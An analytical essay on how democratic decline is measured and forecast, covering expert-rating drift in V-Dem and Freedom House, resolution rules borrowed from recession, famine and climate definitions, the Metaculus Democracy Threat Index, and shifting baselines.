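Gorokhovskaia argues that Freedom House's procedure guards against scoring by mood. Analysts need a real event and evidence of its effect to lower a score, not just an impression. In 2022, 72% of them were based outside the United States. These rules probably stop some careless downgrades, but they cannot stop reviewers from gradually accepting smaller events as sufficient, or from looking harder for bad events than for good ones.

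Knutsen and colleagues at V-Dem looked for signs of growing pessimism in their own data. If everyone had become gloomier, scores should have fallen a little in most countries and on most questions. Instead, they found that between 2012 and 2022 scores clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and did not clearly change in more than 100. Scores fell most often on questions about free expression and the repression of civil society, and least often on questions about elections.

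This is good evidence against a mood that affects experts on every country equally. It is weaker evidence against a mood that affects them mainly when there is bad news to interpret, or mainly on vague questions. Little and Meng calculate that if experts wrongly marked down ten countries by a fifth of the scale, the world average would fall by 0.01. At that rate, 37 such countries would be enough to produce the whole fall in the electoral index. But the experts on each of those countries would have to share the same large error, which seems unlikely when so many of the governments really did attack the press and the courts.

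V-Dem also lets experts revise their old scores, so an expert who had grown more pessimistic might lower earlier ratings that now seemed too generous. From 2019 on, fewer than 1.4% of experts changed their scores on any given question, and those who did showed no consistent lean towards pessimism. This is limited evidence that standards have held steady, because experts whose standards have drifted usually don't notice and so have no reason to revise. The central difficulty, which Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model probably could not correct for all the experts on a country becoming stricter together. Since 2020 V-Dem has asked new experts to rate selected dates back to 1900, in the hope that a longer view will steady their judgement.

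A third reply came from Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys American political scientists about democracy. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) asked 544 of them about work for V-Dem. The 60 whom V-Dem had invited gave 12 of 13 countries higher democracy ratings than the other experts did. Experts who posted about American democracy on Twitter every week rated it 66 out of 100, while those who did not use Twitter rated it 65. The experts also consistently rated American democracy about ten points higher than the public did.

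So V-Dem does not seem to recruit unusual pessimists. But the survey compares its coders with other scholars in the field, and the dispute is about whether the coders' own standards have changed. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that if the whole discipline became stricter after 2010, both groups would have shifted together. Their regular surveys began only in 2017, too late to detect such a change.

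### Predicting what the experts would have said

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, found a neater way to compare the two kinds of indicator. They collected 26 observable facts about each country, such as the vote shares of the largest parties, the number of consecutive elections held and whether the government had changed hands. They trained a machine-learning model to predict experts' scores from these facts, using data from before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding. They then applied the model to the facts for 2000 to 2022 to predict the scores experts would have given by their old standards.

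The predictions for V-Dem's electoral index stay close to the real scores. The real average peaks in 2012 and falls by 0.037 by 2022. The predicted average peaks later, in 2017, and falls by only 0.011. The gap between them is widest in 2022, at 0.048. Weitzel and colleagues suggest that "stasis" describes the result better than backsliding, and Little and Meng note that the predicted decline is well within the margin of error.

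Freedom House does much worse. By 2022 its actual average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.526, while the predicted average was 0.641. The gap appears around 2006, when Freedom House reworded several questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that its ratings are probably not reliable for tracking change over time. The new procedure may well be better, but a forecast that spans such a change has to predict the organisation's methods as well as the decline.

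Either of the original explanations could account for the remaining gap in V-Dem, because the program's predictions are based on the assumption that observable facts mean the same thing after 2000 as before. Real scores would fall below the predictions if experts became stricter, but also if rulers learned to hold tidy multiparty elections after silencing their critics, since the facts would then look better than the reality. Hungary, India and Turkey are among the countries where the program predicts higher scores than V-Dem's experts give, and observers have described rulers using subtle methods there for years. Weitzel and colleagues answer that serious attacks on the press should eventually help the ruling party at the polls, and so affect the observable facts at the next election. Little and Meng rely on the same assumption.

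### An experiment on the experts

In 2024 Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, a team that included several V-Dem researchers, tested the experts directly by adding a short survey to V-Dem's annual questionnaire (*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, 2025). About a fifth of the eligible experts, 334 in all, completed it. The researchers asked them how democracy had changed over the past decade in the world and in their own country. For comparison, they also asked how restaurants in that country had changed, which should have nothing to do with democracy. Roughly half the experts, chosen at random, got the question about the world first.

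Of the experts, 88% thought global democracy had declined. Those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about their own country. If gloom about the world causes gloom about their own country, experts should rate their own country lower when they have just been thinking about the world. The effects below are on a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement).

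| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country asked about first | World asked about first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Marquardt and colleagues find this reassuring because, on their reading, the question about the world made experts slightly more negative about restaurants but did not affect their judgement of democracy, where they have expertise. The figures do not quite support that contrast. The interval for democracy includes zero, but it also includes the whole estimated effect on restaurants, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. With this many experts, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05.

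The main problem is that changing the order of questions is a weak test of whether standards drift over years, and a larger sample would not fix that. A school's teachers might become a little stricter every year for ten years. If we then asked half of them to think about falling standards before marking an essay, both halves could still give it the same mark. That result would show that the reminder made no difference on the day, but it would not reveal the ten-year change, because both halves went through it. V-Dem's experts had all read the same decade of news before the survey started, so any effect it had on their standards would cancel out when the researchers compared the two groups. Marquardt and colleagues say that the treatment may have been weak, since it gave the experts no new information.

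The survey also measured impressions of a trend, not the ratings that go into V-Dem's indices. When the researchers later compared the two, experts' ratings of the questions behind the liberal index were more closely linked to their view of their own country than to their view of the world, as one would hope. Simulations suggested that if the experts' pessimism about the world turned into equally strong optimism, the typical change in a rating over the decade would go from −0.03 to 0.04.

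Marquardt and colleagues call this effect minor, which is true on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average decline in these experts' ratings was only about 0.03. If pessimism caused the difference, experts with neutral views would have recorded almost no decline. The comparison cannot show that pessimism was the cause, because experts whose own countries really deteriorated would also be more pessimistic about the world. Still, the result leaves more room for bias than the summary suggests.

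A test better suited to slow drift would compare ratings of the same material made in different years. V-Dem could give new experts an anonymized description of an election from 2000 and see whether they rate it lower than experts did at the time.

### The United States in 2025

The scores for the United States in Donald Trump's first year back in office show how much measures of the same events can differ. The electoral and liberal indices come from V-Dem, and the other two sets of figures come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*.

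| Measure | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| V-Dem electoral index | 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

All four indices fell, but V-Dem's liberal index fell nine times as far as the Economist Intelligence Unit's, measured as a share of each index's scale. In V-Dem's data, this was by far the largest one-year drop in American history. Worldwide, only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 fell further from the year before.

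Much of the gap comes from what each organisation measures. V-Dem's liberal index relies heavily on checks on the executive, where its experts saw the most damage. Nord and colleagues report that its score for Congress's ability to constrain the president lost a third of its value in a year and reached its lowest point in over a century. Freedom House spreads its 100 points evenly over 25 questions, so weaker checks can affect only some of them, and it waits for evidence that a change has had an effect. The Economist Intelligence Unit includes political participation and political culture, which can hold steady or improve while a president takes power from the legislature.

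V-Dem's two indices differ partly because experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years. The American scores for 2025 therefore still use ratings of the 2024 election, which V-Dem points out limits how far the electoral index could fall. Nord and colleagues write that the electoral components of American democracy "remain stable – for now". Some of that stability is real, since other ratings, such as those on voting rights, could have changed and barely did, but the ratings of election conduct could not have changed whatever happened in 2025. Experts will first be able to update them for the midterm elections of November 2026.

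Little and Meng's favourite indicator, whether the incumbent party lost the last election, would have given an even stranger reading. The Democrats lost the presidential election in November 2024 and handed over power, so the indicator would have shown the United States at its healthiest throughout 2025.

V-Dem's large drop may reflect stricter experts. Its uncertainty range for the 2025 liberal score, which should contain the true value with a probability of 68%, runs from 0.51 to 0.62. The previous year's score of 0.75 is well outside that range, so ordinary disagreement among experts is an unlikely explanation. But the model that produces the range assumes that experts' standards stay constant, so the range makes no allowance for experts all becoming stricter at once. Shared political sympathies are also easiest to suspect when experts rate American politics. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues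 found that political scientists' ratings of 30 aspects of American democracy match those of Democratic voters closely, with a correlation of around 0.8, and those of Republicans much less. That could mean the experts lean Democratic, or that Democrats judged these matters more accurately.

Three organisations with different methods all recorded a decline, so one likely took place, but its size is much less certain. A forecaster who in 2024 gave a high probability to "a serious decline in American democracy" could claim success by citing V-Dem, and a critic could dispute that by citing Freedom House's three-point decline.

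### Hungary votes

Little and Meng agreed with V-Dem that democracy had declined in Hungary. V-Dem had for years classed the country as an electoral autocracy, which holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had won every parliamentary election since 2010. In April 2026 it lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won more than two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded.

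Hungary's score on the incumbent-loss indicator went from the worst possible value to the best overnight when Fidesz lost the election, but the courts and media that Orbán's governments had spent sixteen years reshaping did not change. Another of Little and Meng's indicators, the winning party's share of seats, barely changed, because Fidesz had held about two-thirds of parliament and Tisza now does. That indicator doesn't depend on whether the dominant party was the incumbent or the challenger.

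The result also counts against the experts' view, though it does not refute it. A ruling party can lose an unfair election, and the Venezuelan opposition's landslide in 2015 did not save democracy there. But such a defeat is more likely where elections are fair. Suppose ruling parties lose a third of fair elections and a tenth of badly tilted ones. Someone who was 90% sure that Hungary's elections were badly tilted should now be about 73% sure. People who expected Orbán to refuse to leave should revise their view more, because a concession was very unlikely if they were right.

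Anyone who has made a forecast about Hungary using V-Dem's index should say now which edition of the data will decide it, because V-Dem's experts can revise their old ratings when they add scores for 2026. They could justifiably raise only the 2026 scores, treating that year's election as a change in the country, or also raise their ratings of the elections Fidesz won in 2018 and 2022, having decided that they had been too harsh.

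A government's concession after losing an election is a very good indicator that voters can still remove a government, but it reveals little about whether judges are independent or newspapers are free. It is also available only every few years. Expert ratings are still the only broad measure of judicial independence and press freedom, and a forecast of a small change in those ratings is partly a forecast of how strict the experts will be.

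## How can the outcome be written so that a question can be settled?

People who agree on an indicator still need resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, including which reading counts as a yes and who takes it. Economists have had to write such rules for recessions, aid agencies for famines and climate scientists for a limit on warming. None of these outcomes has a natural starting date. Each group has found a method that produces an answer most people accept, though each method has a drawback.

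### A committee that rules afterwards

Output, jobs and sales turn down in different months when an economy enters a recession, so the recession has no exact starting day. Statistical agencies also later revise the figures for all three. In the United States, a committee of economists sets the dates. The president of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, appoints its members. The committee picks the month when economic activity peaked and the month when it reached its low point, and the recession is the time between them.

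NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The dating committee looks mainly at six monthly series, including employment, personal income and industrial production, and has no fixed rule for weighing them. A very deep decline can count as a recession even if it is short. Activity peaked in February 2020 and hit bottom in April, but the committee still called the decline a recession because it was so large and widespread.

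The committee waits until it has no doubt before announcing a peak or trough. Since 1980 it has taken 4 to 12 months to announce a peak, with an average of about 7, and 8 to 21 months to announce a trough, with an average of about 15. These delays are long compared with the recessions themselves, since NBER puts the average American recession since 1945 at 10.3 months. In April 1991 the committee announced a recession that had ended in March, and in June 2020 it again announced one that was already over. In 2001 the announcement came in the recession's last month.

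A forecasting question that relies on the committee therefore needs one date when forecasts close and a later date when the answer is settled. "Will a US recession begin by the end of 2027?" can close to new forecasts on 31 December 2027, but the organisers should wait at least another year before they answer no. If they answer sooner, they could penalise people who correctly forecast a recession that began in October but that the committee had not yet announced.

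Under a popular, quicker rule, any two consecutive quarters of falling real gross domestic product count as a recession, and anyone with the published figures can apply it. But the rule misses the 2001 recession, which had no two such quarters in a row, and it would count two tiny dips even if almost nobody lost a job. A quarter that shrank in the first official estimate may also turn out to have grown in a later one, so a question that uses the rule has to specify which estimate counts.

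The authority of NBER's recession-dating committee rests mostly on habit. The Richmond Fed calls it the official arbiter of recession dates, while NBER itself says "quasi-official". The Commerce Department began printing the dates in 1961 without endorsing them, and the government publishes no rival list. It also helps that the committee, formed in 1978, has never changed a date it had announced. The committee names months and quarters but not days, so users who need a day have to choose one. FRED's *NBER based Recession Indicators for the United States*, a widely used data series, places each turning point in the middle of its month, a convention its notes describe as arbitrary.

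A similar committee could rule on whether a democracy had declined, but its job would be harder. Such declines are rarer than recessions, so it would have fewer precedents, and its rulings would be more likely to divide people politically. The recession committee also dates changes in direction, regardless of the level of economic activity. It placed the end of one recession in June 2009, although payroll jobs did not pass their earlier peak until May 2014. A question about lasting loss has to ask about the level of democracy, because a committee that dated only changes in direction would declare the decline over once things stopped getting worse, even if the country had become a dictatorship.

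### Several thresholds at once

Many aid agencies and governments use a shared system, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has a written rule for famine. Under IPC (2024), an area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

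Requiring all three conditions makes false alarms less likely. A measles outbreak can raise the death rate where food is plentiful, and a bad month can leave many households short of food before any children waste away. But the rule can only be met late, because one of its conditions is that people are already dying in large numbers. According to the IPC factsheet, many will have died by the time anyone declares a famine.

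The rule also needs three sets of measurements from places where surveyors may not be able to work. If they have an independent 60% chance of measuring each outcome, they will get all three only 22% of the time, but at least two 65% of the time. The IPC allows for missing measurements with a lower standard, "reasonable evidence", under which analysts need clear evidence for two thresholds and may infer that the area has probably passed the third. In practice, the same obstacle tends to stop every survey, so the lower standard helps less than it would if the chances were independent.

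In September 2025, ReliefWeb's *Sudan Food Security Alert September 2025* (2025) warned that famine was "possibly ongoing" in the besieged Sudanese town of El Fasher. The analysts had to use the label "Famine Possible" because nobody may officially classify a famine until the Famine Review Committee, a panel of independent experts, has examined the evidence. The committee published its finding on 3 November, when El Fasher had already changed hands and people were fleeing it. According to IPC's *Sudan* (2025), El Fasher and another besieged town, Kadugli, had been in famine as of September, with reasonable evidence. WFP USA's *Famine Conditions Confirmed in Sudan’s El Fasher and Kadugli* reported that both towns had passed all three thresholds, but did not mention that the standard lets analysts infer one of them.

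A third town, Dilling, was probably in the same state as Kadugli, but it got no classification because there was too little data. In December 2025, surveyors found acute malnutrition in 34% of young children in the locality of Kernoi and 52.9% in Um Baru. IPC's *Famine threshold for acute malnutrition surpassed in two more North Darfur localities* (2026) reported these figures, but it was an alert, and under IPC rules an alert cannot classify an area. The Famine Review Committee added that famine conditions seemed to be continuing in Sudan, but it could not say with confidence where.

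"Will there be a famine in Um Baru by June?" and "Will the IPC classify a famine in Um Baru by June?" are different questions. Only the second is sure to get an answer, and an army can make that answer more likely to be no by keeping surveyors out. A forecaster who gives it a 20% chance may be basing that figure more on whether surveyors can get in than on how much food people have.

Missing data can look like improvement. IPC projected that 19.2 million Sudanese would be in crisis or worse from October 2025 to January 2026, and 19.1 million from February to May. The number fell mainly because analysts could no longer classify several of the worst areas, home to about 841,000 people, and left them out.

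The result also depends on where the boundary is drawn. If 15,000 people are starving in a district of 100,000, the district may fall short of the 20% threshold, while a smaller district drawn around the same people would pass it. People can also leave the area. The Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp near El Fasher, in July 2024, but by September 2025 the camp had emptied, and its former residents may have been just as hungry elsewhere.

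The agencies' warnings are harder to check than their classifications. IPC's *Sudan* (2026), a snapshot from May, listed 14 Sudanese areas with a "risk of famine", down from 20 in November 2025. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) reported 13 on 27 November 2026, along with malnutrition above the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur. IPC defines a risk of famine as a realistic chance that the worst case happens, and explicitly not as the most likely outcome. Such a warning may be right for donors, but it gives no probability, so neither a famine nor the lack of one would show that it was wrong.

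### A long average

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, but they did not specify how many years of temperatures to average. A single year is a poor guide because El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, can temporarily raise the global temperature by a tenth of a degree or more. Climate scientists therefore read the limit as applying to an average over decades. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used 20 years and dated a crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds the limit.

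This makes the answer stable but very late. Suppose the world warms steadily by 0.025°C a year and the underlying trend reaches 1.5°C in 2030. The 20 years centred on 2030 end in about 2040, so nobody could confirm the crossing from measurements until then, when the trend would have reached 1.75°C.

The first calendar year above 1.5°C was 2024, at about 1.55°C by the World Meteorological Organization's estimate. The following year was slightly cooler, though the average for 2023 to 2025 was still above 1.5°C in the records of Copernicus, the European Union's climate service. Estimates of the long-term level were about 1.4°C at the start of 2026, so the world has not yet crossed the limit on the 20-year reading. The El Niño now under way could be one of the most intense on record, according to FAO. It may soon bring another year above 1.5°C, but that would not settle whether the world has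 crossed the limit on the 20-year reading.

Scientists can shorten the wait by averaging the past ten years of measurements with a forecast of the next ten. This settles the question about a decade sooner, but the answer then depends on a climate model, which is a problem if the question was meant to test climate models. The long average doesn't depend on a model, and several groups calculate global temperature independently. Their records differ slightly, though, and if the world is warming by 0.025°C a year, a difference of 0.1°C between two records shifts the crossing date by four years.

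The same trade-off applies to democracy scores. Averaging over several years stops one odd rating from deciding a question, but it hides a sudden collapse. V-Dem's liberal score for the United States fell by 0.18 in 2025, which would have lowered a previously steady ten-year average by only 0.018.

### Thirty-nine small questions

Another approach is to ask many small questions instead of one big one. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, tried this in 2025 with Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's probabilities for future events. Together they produced the US Democracy Threat Index.

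Bright Line Watch published a list of 39 questions, each about an event that either happens or does not happen within a two-year period. Examples include whether US authorities will transfer any current or former citizen to a prison abroad, and whether the losing presidential candidate will refuse to concede before the electors meet. Forecasters give a probability for each event in 2025–2026 and another for 2027–2028. The index is the average of the 39 probabilities (Metaculus, 2025). Multiplying it by 39 gives the number of events that forecasters expect, so an index of 40% means they expect about 16.

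By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still tracked for 2025–2026 had occurred, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Four of the questions had resolved yes before the tournament opened on 11 December 2025. The seven that followed included the five that forecasters had rated most likely. Most of the other 26 cannot resolve no until the period ends on 31 December 2026.

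Some of the questions did not work. One was whether the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission would approve a merger worth $5 billion after someone involved had spent $1 million on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. These agencies can go to court to block a merger, but they do not normally approve one. Metaculus annulled the question because it misdescribed the agencies' role and because the answer depended on when they had become involved, which is not public. The question also failed the clairvoyance test because "approve" had no clear meaning.

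Metaculus also mistakenly resolved as "yes" a question on whether federal military forces would deploy on non-routine domestic missions in three or more large metropolitan areas. Answering that question requires somebody to decide which missions are routine. Metaculus annulled it too, and relaunched it in July 2026.

Forecasters gave low probabilities to two events that qualified. The Department of Homeland Security gave the prison company GEO Group a contract worth over $100 million without competition, after the company donated $1 million to a fundraising group linked to Trump. Forecasters had put the chance of such an award at 13%. They put the chance of a senior military leader joining an election campaign or taking a civilian executive post at 7%, but Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for the House of Representatives on 20 January 2026. That question's title refers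 to active-duty leaders, but its detailed criteria also cover people who left active duty less than six months earlier, as Lacore had.

Her candidacy was a matter of public record, yet the question was still open in July, when two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, pointed it out. When the question resolved yes, a forecast of 7% had a Brier score of about 0.86. If nobody had noticed her candidacy and the question had resolved no, the same forecast would have scored about 0.005. The difference depends far more on whether forecasters had read the news and the fine print than on whether they understood American democracy. People who worry about the army's neutrality are also probably not thinking of a former officer's campaign for Congress.

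The index is hard to interpret as a deadline approaches. Suppose the danger of an event is constant, and forecasters correctly give it a 45% chance of happening in the last 142 days of 2026. On 1 January, the same danger would have justified a forecast of about 78% for the whole year. The forecast falls by more than 30 points although the danger hasn't changed. Bright Line Watch corrects for this by assuming a constant hazard rate, and finds that most forecasts for 2025–2026 have been fairly stable since January. The exception is whether the Justice Department will announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure, which has become more likely.

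Yes-or-no questions also can't measure further change once the answer is yes. One question is whether at least ten people affiliated with the president will receive a pardon or commutation, and eleven would count the same as a thousand. All eight events that forecasters think at least 75% likely in 2027–2028 already happened in 2025–2026, so those questions can do little to show that things are getting worse.

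Many of the questions also ask only whether someone attempts something. Bright Line Watch's experts think that if the Justice Department announces an investigation of a leading opponent in 2027–2028, the first such case has a 79% chance of leading to charges, but only a 7% chance of leading to a conviction by the end of 2030. Attempts are easier to date than their effects, and a failed attempt may even show that the courts work.

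### Agreement about the future, disagreement about the past

The AI forecasts provided an unplanned test of how the questions were worded. Bright Line Watch compared the Metaculus community's probabilities with the median forecast of three AI systems. The correlation was 0.30 for 26 open questions about 2025–2026 and 0.88 for 38 questions about 2027–2028. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of forecasts rise and fall together exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

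Bright Line Watch attributes much of the disagreement about 2025–2026 to forecasters having to decide whether past events met the criteria. For 2027–2028, there were no events to interpret yet. Individual forecasts are the best evidence for this explanation. With just over five months of 2025–2026 left, Preseen gave a 67% chance that the president or another official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a federal court order in that period. It gave 15% for the whole of 2027–2028. These numbers are reasonable if Preseen thought that a past event might already count, but they make little sense as estimates of future danger. On a question about delays to official economic statistics, the AI systems' explanations differed over whether a delay caused by a government shutdown would qualify.

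The two correlations exaggerate the effect, though. The 2027–2028 set includes questions about events that happened in 2025–2026, and almost everyone expects those events to happen again. Without these questions, the correlation drops from 0.88 to 0.65, which removes about two fifths of the gap. The open questions for 2025–2026 also had mostly low probabilities, with none above 45% on Metaculus by August, and a narrow range of values can easily weaken a correlation. The forecasts also came from different weeks.

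Some of the disagreement also came from missing information, which is not evidence of bad wording. On the question of Lacore's candidacy, two AI systems had a fact that the Metaculus forecasters had missed. The crowd gave 7% and the AI median was 99%. With only 26 questions, one gap that large lowers the correlation a good deal.

The 2027–2028 questions may be ambiguous despite their higher correlation. Two people can both give 15% to an event while understanding it differently, and neither will find out until something happens that counts on one reading but not the other. If ambiguity is the main problem, the correlation for 2027–2028 should fall as disputable events occur in that period. If it stays near 0.65 for the events that did not happen in 2025–2026, the composition of the two sets and the time left probably explain more than ambiguity does. Question writers could find ambiguities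 sooner by asking several people to apply each draft question to past years, separately, and rewriting those on which they disagree.

### Who chose the questions

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted a measure of American democracy that might persuade someone who thinks its critics are hysterical. In *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* he argues that the usual indices rely too heavily on expert opinion to do that. Anyone can read this index's questions and see how they combine, and a few partisans can't easily shift a crowd's median forecast.

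He also likes that forecasts can change before anything irreversible happens. A record of events shows only that the government has not cancelled an election yet, while a forecast can show the chance of a cancellation rising from 10% to 50%. This is the best argument for using forecasts, but the index makes poor use of it. All 39 questions count equally, so that alarming change would raise the index by about one point, the same as a rise from 55% to 95% in the chance of ten pardons. Anyone interested in the gravest dangers would do better to look at those questions directly.

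Alexander worries most about the choice of questions. The corruption questions, for example, mention spending on a cryptocurrency linked to the president. Without that item, they would have missed a form of corruption that only Republicans have practised so far, but including it raises the suspicion that the writers searched harder for Republican misdeeds than for Democratic ones. He sees no way for the writers to prove otherwise.

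The same problem undermines the index's historical figures. Metaculus filled in answers for 2021–2022 and 2023–2024 by checking whether the events had happened then, and the 2025–2026 figure is higher. But the questions were written in 2025, and people tend to write questions about whatever is in the news. Suppose there are 100 possible kinds of abuse and a random 30 of them happen in every two-year period. Partway through one period, somebody writes 39 questions, 20 of them about abuses already under way. That period's score will be at least 51%, while the expected score for any earlier period is 30%, even though abuse is no more common. Something like this could well have happened here, because Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) described the index as newly launched in October 2025, more than nine months into the first forecast period.

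Filling in past answers takes judgement too. When Metaculus announced the prizes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that it had cleared the Biden administration of bending the rules to protect the president's family, despite the lenient plea deal the Justice Department offered his son. Metaculus pointed out that Bright Line Watch had also criticised Biden harshly, but promised to reconsider the word "nonpartisan".

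Alexander trusts the comparison between 2025–2026 and 2027–2028 more, since forecasters were looking ahead in both cases. He notes that the forecast for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%. The approaching deadline cannot explain that fall, because the period had not begun. He expects the index to become more useful over time, as the biases of 2025 matter less. A fixed list protects against tailoring, but it also gives rulers time to find methods not on it. A list written with one president in view would mislead most in the use he has in mind, which is comparing what would happen to the index under a Republican and a Democratic president after 2028.

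### One vague claim, three questions

The claim that American democracy will be badly damaged by the end of 2028 is hard to settle as worded. People would argue about whether it had come true after almost any outcome between a coup and a complete recovery.

The question could be "Will the Economist Intelligence Unit give the United States less than 7 out of 10 for 2028?" The score for 2025 was 7.65. The answer would be clear as soon as the 2028 score was published, and the score covers much more than elections. But 6.99 and 7.01 would give opposite answers even though they describe practically the same conditions, and the organisation might change its method before 2028. Metaculus' *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index* has a deadline of 2040, and an early group of 33 forecasters gave it a 30% chance. One bad year followed by a full recovery would count as a yes. Requiring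 three bad years in a row would come closer to measuring a lasting loss, but would delay the answer by at least two years.

The claim could also be written as "Will Bright Line Watch's experts rate American democracy at 50 or below, out of 100, in their last survey of 2028?" Metaculus' *How will Bright Line Watch experts rate US democracy* (2025) already covers the ratings at the end of earlier years. Unlike a list of events, expert ratings can reflect an abuse that nobody had thought of when the question was written. But a yes might only mean that the experts had become stricter. The choice of survey also matters, because the average rating was 67 just before Trump's second term, 53 in April 2025 and 60 in July 2026.

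The question could instead be "Will at least 15 of the 38 remaining Threat Index events occur in 2027–2028?" People who disagree about what democracy is can still check a contract or a court record, and annulling one bad question would do little harm. The threshold has to be well above 11, because 11 events had already occurred in 2025–2026 with months to go, and a lower threshold could indicate damage when the country had merely stayed as it was. Even then, a retired officer's election campaign would count as much as the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court.

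The three versions could easily produce different answers. If the government uses methods not on the list, the experts' rating will probably fall while the count of events barely moves. If a president attempts fifteen of the listed abuses and the courts stop nearly all of them, the count will reach 15, but many experts may conclude that the checks held. Whoever makes the vague claim should therefore pick one version before 2028.

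## What happens when the standard of comparison moves?

A claim of decline compares a later state with an earlier one, so people who agree on an indicator and a deadline can still disagree about which earlier state to use. The figures below are for an invented fish stock that biologists survey every ten years.

| Year | Stock (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 100 |
| 1990 | 80 |
| 2000 | 60 |
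| 2010 | 50 |
| 2020 | 45 |

In 2010 a biologist forecasts that a fish stock will be at least a quarter below normal in 2020. In 2020 the stock is 55% below its 1980 level but only 10% below its 2010 level, so the forecast is right if "normal" means the 1980 level and wrong if it means the 2010 level. The figures for the past can change too. If the survey team discovers that it counted many fish twice in 1980 and revises that year's figure from 100 to 58, the stock in 2020 is only 22% below its 1980 level, and the forecast is also wrong on that baseline.

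Baseline drift is a change over time in the reference state or the standard of judgement. It can affect what people remember as normal, how widely they apply a word such as "abuse", and the published figures for past years.

### Forgetting what was normal

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described shifting baseline syndrome in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that smaller stock as normal. Each generation may measure its own losses correctly while nobody notices the total loss.

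In Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of the older fishermen who worked with beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore) recognised one species of shark as overexploited, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there. Earlier losses can be overlooked even when written records exist. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, a British conservation body set restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, in the North Sea, in 2012 using only the previous ten years of data. This left out two centuries of loss, even though historical records show that the area has changed greatly since the early nineteenth century.

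*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared older and younger people's views of their environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, meaning they remembered a richer environment or had noticed more change. The pattern was most consistent for depleted resources such as fish, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures, but Soga and Gaston suspect that fisheries researchers who found no age difference may not have published. All the studies compared age groups at a single time, so none tracked how people's baselines changed over the years.

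Older people might also remember an abundance that never existed. Soga and Gaston doubt that this matters much, because nearly all the studies come from places where the environment has deteriorated. That supports older people's belief in a decline, but they could still be wrong about its size.

People's sense of normal weather can also shift within their own lifetimes. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared places whose recent temperatures had departed by different amounts from the 1981–1990 average. Unusual cold in an already cold season drew extra comment, but not where people had experienced the same cold for more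 than five consecutive years. Unusual heat in humid places stopped drawing extra comment even sooner, although that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues conclude that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier.

They also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Even after five to ten years of exposure, mood was still worse in weeks of extreme temperature, so people had stopped remarking on the temperatures without getting used to them. But the number of posts measures surprise, and someone who no longer posts about hot summers may still know that summers used to be cooler.

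A baseline that follows a few years behind can hide a steady change of any size. If the world warms by 0.025°C a year and people compare each year with the weather five years before, each year seems only 0.125°C warmer than normal, which is easily lost in ordinary variation. That is still true after forty years, when the world is 1°C warmer. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections with high emissions, 26% of years in this century were cooler than people would expect.

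### Remembering a better or worse past

Memory can make decline look larger as well as smaller, which wouldn't happen if people only forgot. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked Americans to rate US democracy in earlier years from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with ratings from surveys in those years. Some of Democrats' answers were higher than the original ratings, and others were lower.

| Year | Democrats' rating at the time | Democrats' rating from memory in July 2026 |
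|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 56 | 63 |
| 2019 | 54 | 59 |
| 2020 | 52 | 60 |
| 2024 | 62 | 52 |

Democrats rated current democracy at 50. That is 12 points below the ratings people gave in 2024 and 6 points below those they gave in 2017. Measured from people's memory of those years, the fall is only 2 points since 2024 but 13 since 2017, more than double the fall measured from the 2017 ratings.

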